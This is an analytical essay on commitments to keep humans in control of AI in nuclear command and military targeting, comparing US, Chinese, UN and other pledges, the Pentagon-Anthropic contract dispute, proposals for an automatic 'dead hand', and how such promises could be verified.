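Congress put its own version into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. Section 1638, as the Federation of American Scientists quotes it, is a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. Vaddi thinks this goes further than the other promises in one respect, because if a president left some decisions to a commander in the field, that commander would also have to act before a weapon was used. The statement records what Congress wants but does not ban any particular system or set a penalty.

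For weapons in general, the Pentagon relies on its own directive, which sets a standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not define it. The department can rewrite that directive without asking Congress.

Early in 2026, according to press coverage cited by Vaddi, a Pentagon spokesperson said that a human must remain in the loop for any decision to employ nuclear weapons, and that the department was not considering a policy that would hand the decision to AI. As Vaddi reports it, this assurance covers only the decision, whereas Gen. Cotton's testimony of March 2025 also covered "informing and executing" it. It is unclear whether the administration dropped the broader promise or a spokesperson just shortened it.

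### A resolution that no nuclear power supported

On 1 December 2025, the General Assembly addressed AI in nuclear command for the first time. It demanded "human control and oversight" of all nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies affirming that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

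The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and 22 of the 193 members did not vote. According to the United Nations, the nine opponents were France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

Their reasons differed, as Mennesson and Harjani explain in *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a paper from the Singapore research institute RSIS. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the subject among themselves first. Pakistan complained that the text overlooked both risks outside nuclear command systems and differences in how nuclear states manage those systems. France, Britain and the United States objected that it ignored the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command. Their objection has some merit, because the preamble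 mentions that AI could help verify disarmament but not that it could help a warning crew recognise a false alarm.

The American delegation also objected more broadly to UN involvement. In the debate on a companion resolution about military AI, it warned of "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

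General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and this one does not define "human control" or "oversight". Its second request applies only to systems that include AI, so it could leave out the automatic mode of Russia's Perimeter, which would not need AI. The general demand for human control does cover Perimeter, but Russia voted against it.

India has since moved closer to the other declarations. In October 2026 its delegate told the Assembly that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (News India Times, 2026). The 2025 resolution cites American, Chinese, French and British declarations, but none from Russia, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

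Two hypothetical arrangements show how much the wording matters. In one, software alone concludes from satellite and radar data that an attack is under way, and the president decides based on its report. In the other, the president approves a plan to destroy an opponent's mobile launchers, and armed drones and missiles then choose their own targets as the launchers move. Vaddi can imagine the United States wanting something like the drone plan in 30 years, though none of its nuclear delivery systems works that way now. The table gives a plain reading of each text, but a government's lawyers might interpret the texts differently.

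| Commitment | Form | May software alone assess the attack? | May software choose targets after the president's order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Policy of one administration | No, if the assessment is critical to "informing" the decision | No, if the choice is critical to "executing" it |
| France and the United Kingdom | National policy | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason |
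| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Matching sentence in two accounts of a meeting | Yes | Yes |
| Section 1638 | Statement of policy in US law | Yes | No, if choosing targets is part of "execution" |
| General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Non-binding resolution | No | Unclear, since it covers command systems and not weapons |
| India, 2026 | Statement at the UN | Yes | Yes |

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The earlier meetings produced an agreement to improve communication on AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Axios reported in September that the two governments had agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI.

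The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a more specific account of what the presidents had agreed. He said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Later in the same interview, he said the agreement meant that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports all three versions.

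A commitment to involve a person in every military decision requires more than a commitment to involve a person in launching a major operation. US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. Under the first commitment, someone would have had to look at each target. Under the second, one general's order to begin would have been enough, and software could have selected and attacked all 1,000. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", because a person who receives a notification is arguably involved.

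The Chinese account does not settle which version is right. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, but does not mention military operations. The 2026 understanding may be wider than the 2024 one, but the evidence for it is weaker. Both governments published the same sentence in 2024, while for 2026 outsiders have an American minister's paraphrase of a promise and a Chinese newspaper's report of a general principle.

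Trump and Xi met Vladimir Putin on the same day. The three declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* notes that the leaders set no deadline or format for the talks. The dialogue could still matter for AI because it would include Russia, which has the best-documented automatic option and is missing from the 2024 statement.

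### Geneva, November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. *Artificial intelligence and international security*, a chapter in SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, reports growing support for a two-tier structure that would prohibit weapons nobody could use lawfully and regulate the rest. In June 2026, states also held the first UN meeting on military AI more generally, a three-day "informal exchange" in Geneva described in Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

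UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on binding rules to start by the end of 2026, but they will not. On 21 November the parties to the convention agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding, according to the Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (WFTV, 2026).

Campaigners blamed both Russia and the United States. Diplomats who took part told The Guardian that the Russians had deliberately dragged out the talks while the Americans looked for a consensus, according to the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine. More than 100 states wanted new law, and China was among those that supported a new protocol or were ready to. Russia was the most determined opponent of a treaty, but Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement.

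RBC-Ukraine reports that in September American and Russian delegates removed from the draft a requirement that a person check military targets identified by AI before a strike. That is hard to reconcile with Bessent's announcement two months later that a human should be involved in any military decision. The United States may have objected only to putting the rule in a treaty, or it may accept human involvement at the start of an operation but not for each target. The deleted requirement was more precise than anything the two presidents are known to have agreed on.

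It was also broader than most proposals about autonomous weapons, because it could have covered software like Maven. But if the requirement applied only to targets that AI had identified, it would not have caught the error at Minab, because that was a human error.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the United States, the same argument took place over contract terms. The Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude models on classified networks. Anthropic would not allow it to use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for any lawful purpose.

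Anthropic refused to give up the two limits. On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Such a designation can keep a supplier's products out of defence contractors' work for the Pentagon, and Congress created the power mainly with foreign adversaries in mind. Anthropic sued in March. Later that month a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Neither ruling settled the main legal questions.

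The Pentagon's argument was serious because officers and elected officials, unlike a software company, answer to the public for how the armed forces fight. A commander also cannot plan around a tool if its supplier might object to a use in the middle of a war, which was a practical worry because the department depended on a single vendor.

McGuire describes Anthropic's position as a claim that the technology is not ready for autonomous weapons yet, which is narrower than rejecting them altogether. McGuire himself expects the United States to need such weapons eventually. A company that has tested its own model is well placed to make that claim about readiness. The Pentagon's "any lawful purpose" standard did not address that claim, because no general rule of American law requires a person to approve each strike, and a lawful weapon can still be unreliable.

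The dispute had less to do with nuclear weapons than some of the coverage implied. In articles about it, the Pentagon spokesperson repeated the promise of a human in the loop for nuclear use, so the two sides did not obviously disagree on that point. Their terms also left out the most common use of AI in targeting, in which a model ranks targets and an officer approves them. Because the weapon is then not fully autonomous, Anthropic's limit does not apply, however little time the officer has.

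A supplier's limit is also a weak safeguard because it lasts only until the customer finds another supplier, as the Pentagon apparently did with xAI's Grok. A company whose model runs on a classified network probably sees little of what users do with it, so it would have trouble knowing whether they follow its terms. The designation may also have given other suppliers a reason not to ask for limits.

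### Keeping the last decision human

McGuire and Vaddi make a good case for concentrating on the final decision. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the choice to do so would be political as much as military. A president would have to weigh how an enemy's population would react, what allies would do and what the country could live with afterwards. These judgements are harder than estimating whether a strike would destroy a target, which software can do. Vaddi adds that the United States could have fed a war plan into a computer long before modern AI, but chose not to.

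According to McGuire, keeping a person in the launch decision removes a large risk and burdens the president with only a very stressful few minutes. The requirement is also clear. Officials setting limits on AI elsewhere in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would have to decide which of hundreds of programs count, and rivals will draw those limits differently. McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong because he expects AI to greatly improve early warning and detection.

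A president who has never seen the radar data has to decide on the basis of a briefing. If the briefing is wrong, having a human make the decision helps only if that person has some reason to doubt the briefing. Human control is also less clear-cut after the first order. McGuire expects leaders to delegate many later decisions, possibly including some nuclear ones to AI, and insists only that the first decision be human. A single human decision could then authorise hundreds of strikes that nobody had examined, as in Vaddi's drone plan.

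### Limits on warning and options

People who want limits earlier in the process argue that the president decides from a summary, a probability and a short list of options, so whoever or whatever writes these has already settled much of the outcome. The Federation of American Scientists warns that excessive deference can turn a human in the loop into a human on the loop, who watches the software decide, even if the rules stay the same. RSIS adds that a model's recommendation can seem more objective than a person's, and that an enemy could tamper with training data in ways that stay hidden until a crisis.

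Suppose a fault in the warning software produces a convincing false attack once in 200 years, and a president with no other information would order a launch one time in four. The human decision then cuts mistaken launches from one in 200 years to one in 800. If officers can also telephone the radar crews on a line that bypasses the software, and this exposes nine false attacks in ten, mistaken launches fall to one in 8,000 years. In this example the president's judgement reduces the risk fourfold and the telephone line reduces it tenfold, but a commitment to human control over the final decision would not require anyone to keep the line.

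One objection to limiting AI in warning systems is that people and older equipment also produce false warnings, as they did in 1979 and 1980. A limit that excluded a program able to trace such faults in seconds would make a mistaken launch more likely. France, Britain and the United States raised a version of this objection at the UN. The scope of the limits is also hard to define, because so many ordinary military networks feed into nuclear command.

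This reply is a good argument against a ban, but few people who want limits are asking for one. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, wants realistic testing, and stricter oversight where a failure could cause escalation. Under such conditions, a warning centre could use AI to look for faults while keeping a second source of information that does not depend on AI. The conditions would slow procurement and cost money, but that is a much weaker objection than the risk of losing a useful tool.

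### An automatic response

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made a case for automation in a 2019 essay for War on the Rocks, "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'". They argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons were shrinking the time a president would have between warning and impact, and that the United States might eventually be unable to detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order before the warheads landed. They proposed considering an AI system that would do all three, using responses chosen in advance.

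The argument for such a system is deterrence. An enemy has a reason to attack if it believes it can kill the president and cut the command network before anyone gives an order. If retaliation no longer depends on anyone surviving, the attack gains nothing. Supporters can also say that a person does decide, only earlier and more calmly, by approving the responses in peacetime. On that reading, the system might comply with the 2024 statement even though it would be a fully automated kill chain, because the statement does not say when the human has to exercise control.

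McGuire answers that the United States does not have the problem an automatic system would solve. It has planned extensively for an attack on its leadership, and its commanders trust crews to carry out an order. He thinks Russia built such a system because it trusted its people less. That is at most part of the reason, since a backup also let Soviet leaders wait for proof of an attack. But his main point holds for a country whose submarines can retaliate days after an attack.

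In the example above, an automatic system would also launch on every convincing false attack, which would happen once in 200 years. It would protect the ability to retaliate but remove the chance to notice a mistake. That might be tolerable if an enemy were likely to try a surprise attack on the leadership and nothing else could deter it. Lowther and McGiffin's essay does not establish either condition.

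The argument could get stronger if submarines became easier to find. McGuire doubts that they can be relied on to stay hidden from new sensors and AI over the next five to ten years. Vaddi does not think the danger is close, but says that even a 10% increase in risk could change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces. If submarines did become easier to find, waiting would be riskier, but a government could still respond by dispersing bombers or delegating authority to several commanders in different places. Delegation brings its own risk of unauthorised use, but a person could still question whether the warning made sense.

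### Promises about software

Even someone who accepts one of these positions may doubt that a promise to follow it means much, because human control is harder to inspect than a missile. Inspectors could visit bases and count missiles and warheads under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, which expired in February 2026 without a successor. But Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes run on the same equipment, and an operator can switch between them. If a nuclear command system had a similar setting, its owner could show inspectors one mode and switch to the other after they left.

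Countries may have no way to verify human control of each other's nuclear weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Access to the code would not solve this. A state would be reluctant to show rivals how its warning software works, because they might learn how to deceive it. Even if it shared the code, inspectors would need to know that the program they had read was the one in use. They could record a digital fingerprint, a short value that changes if anyone alters the program, and compare it on the next visit. But the host controls the computer that displays the fingerprint, so it could display a false one. Inspectors also could not tell from the code whether the officer at the console ever disagrees with the software.

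Even unverified promises give officers and officials grounds to object when someone proposes a system that would break them. Vaddi values the 2024 statement because it showed that the two governments shared an intention, and each can now ask the other how it has acted on that intention. A ministry will also find it harder to fund a programme that its government has publicly ruled out. But unverified promises cannot reassure a rival in a crisis, when the rival has most reason to suspect that they no longer apply.

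Physical arrangements are somewhat easier to check. If the warning computers have no connection to the launch equipment, and a crew has to carry a coded message by hand between them, visitors can at least see the gap. They could also look for Podvig's wire from the red light to the lock, though a host could hide it. States could also voluntarily describe their procedures to each other, as the General Assembly urged. A state could give a false description, but it would have to be consistent with exercises that the other side can monitor by satellite and radio.

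A government's own legislators and auditors can check much more than a foreign inspector can. With the right clearances, they could read the software's test results, attend exercises and interview crews. These checks would not satisfy Moscow or Beijing, but they would help establish whether the government is keeping its promise, which also matters to its citizens.

### What a person needs in order to decide

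These positions rest on different assumptions about the person who makes the decision. That person's approval amounts to control only if three conditions hold, and a fourth determines whether anyone else can believe that the person is in control.

| Question | Useful evidence | Who could obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the person have time? | Minutes between receiving the recommendation and the deadline, recorded in exercises | The armed force, and auditors with access |
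| Do they have independent information? | Sensors and telephone lines that bypass the recommending software, and how often staff use them | The same people; foreign visitors might confirm that a separate line exists |
| Can they refuse? | How often people reject bad advice planted in exercises, and what happens to those who do | The same people, if crews can speak freely |
| Can an outsider check? | Inspections, descriptions of procedures and physical separation of systems | Legislators to a large extent, rival governments very little |

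McGuire and Vaddi assume that a president will usually have enough time, sound information and a free choice. Advocates of limits on warning software doubt that the information will be sound. Lowther and McGiffin think the president may run out of time altogether, and sceptics about verification question how anyone else would know whether these conditions were met. Much of this disagreement is factual. Exercises could show how often people standing in for the president question a confident but false assessment. A rate of nine times in ten would considerably strengthen McGuire's case, while one in ten would strengthen the case for limits.

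Refusal is the hardest condition to establish because it depends on what people expect to happen afterwards. An officer who rejects a correct warning may be responsible for thousands of deaths, while one who accepts a false warning can attribute the mistake to the software, the rules and the training, as investigators did for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. A force that wants people to exercise judgement has to protect those who refuse for good reasons and turn out to be wrong, but the published commitments do not address such protection.

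The commitments do not specify the other conditions either. A government could make its promise more exact without signing a treaty or revealing any code. It could require that any warning reaching the president come with at least one assessment that did not pass through AI, that staff disclose where AI produced an option, and that an exercise include a false alarm to count as successful. It could then show legislators the results. Rivals would still have to take much of this on trust, but they would know more about what had been promised than they can learn from the word "involved".
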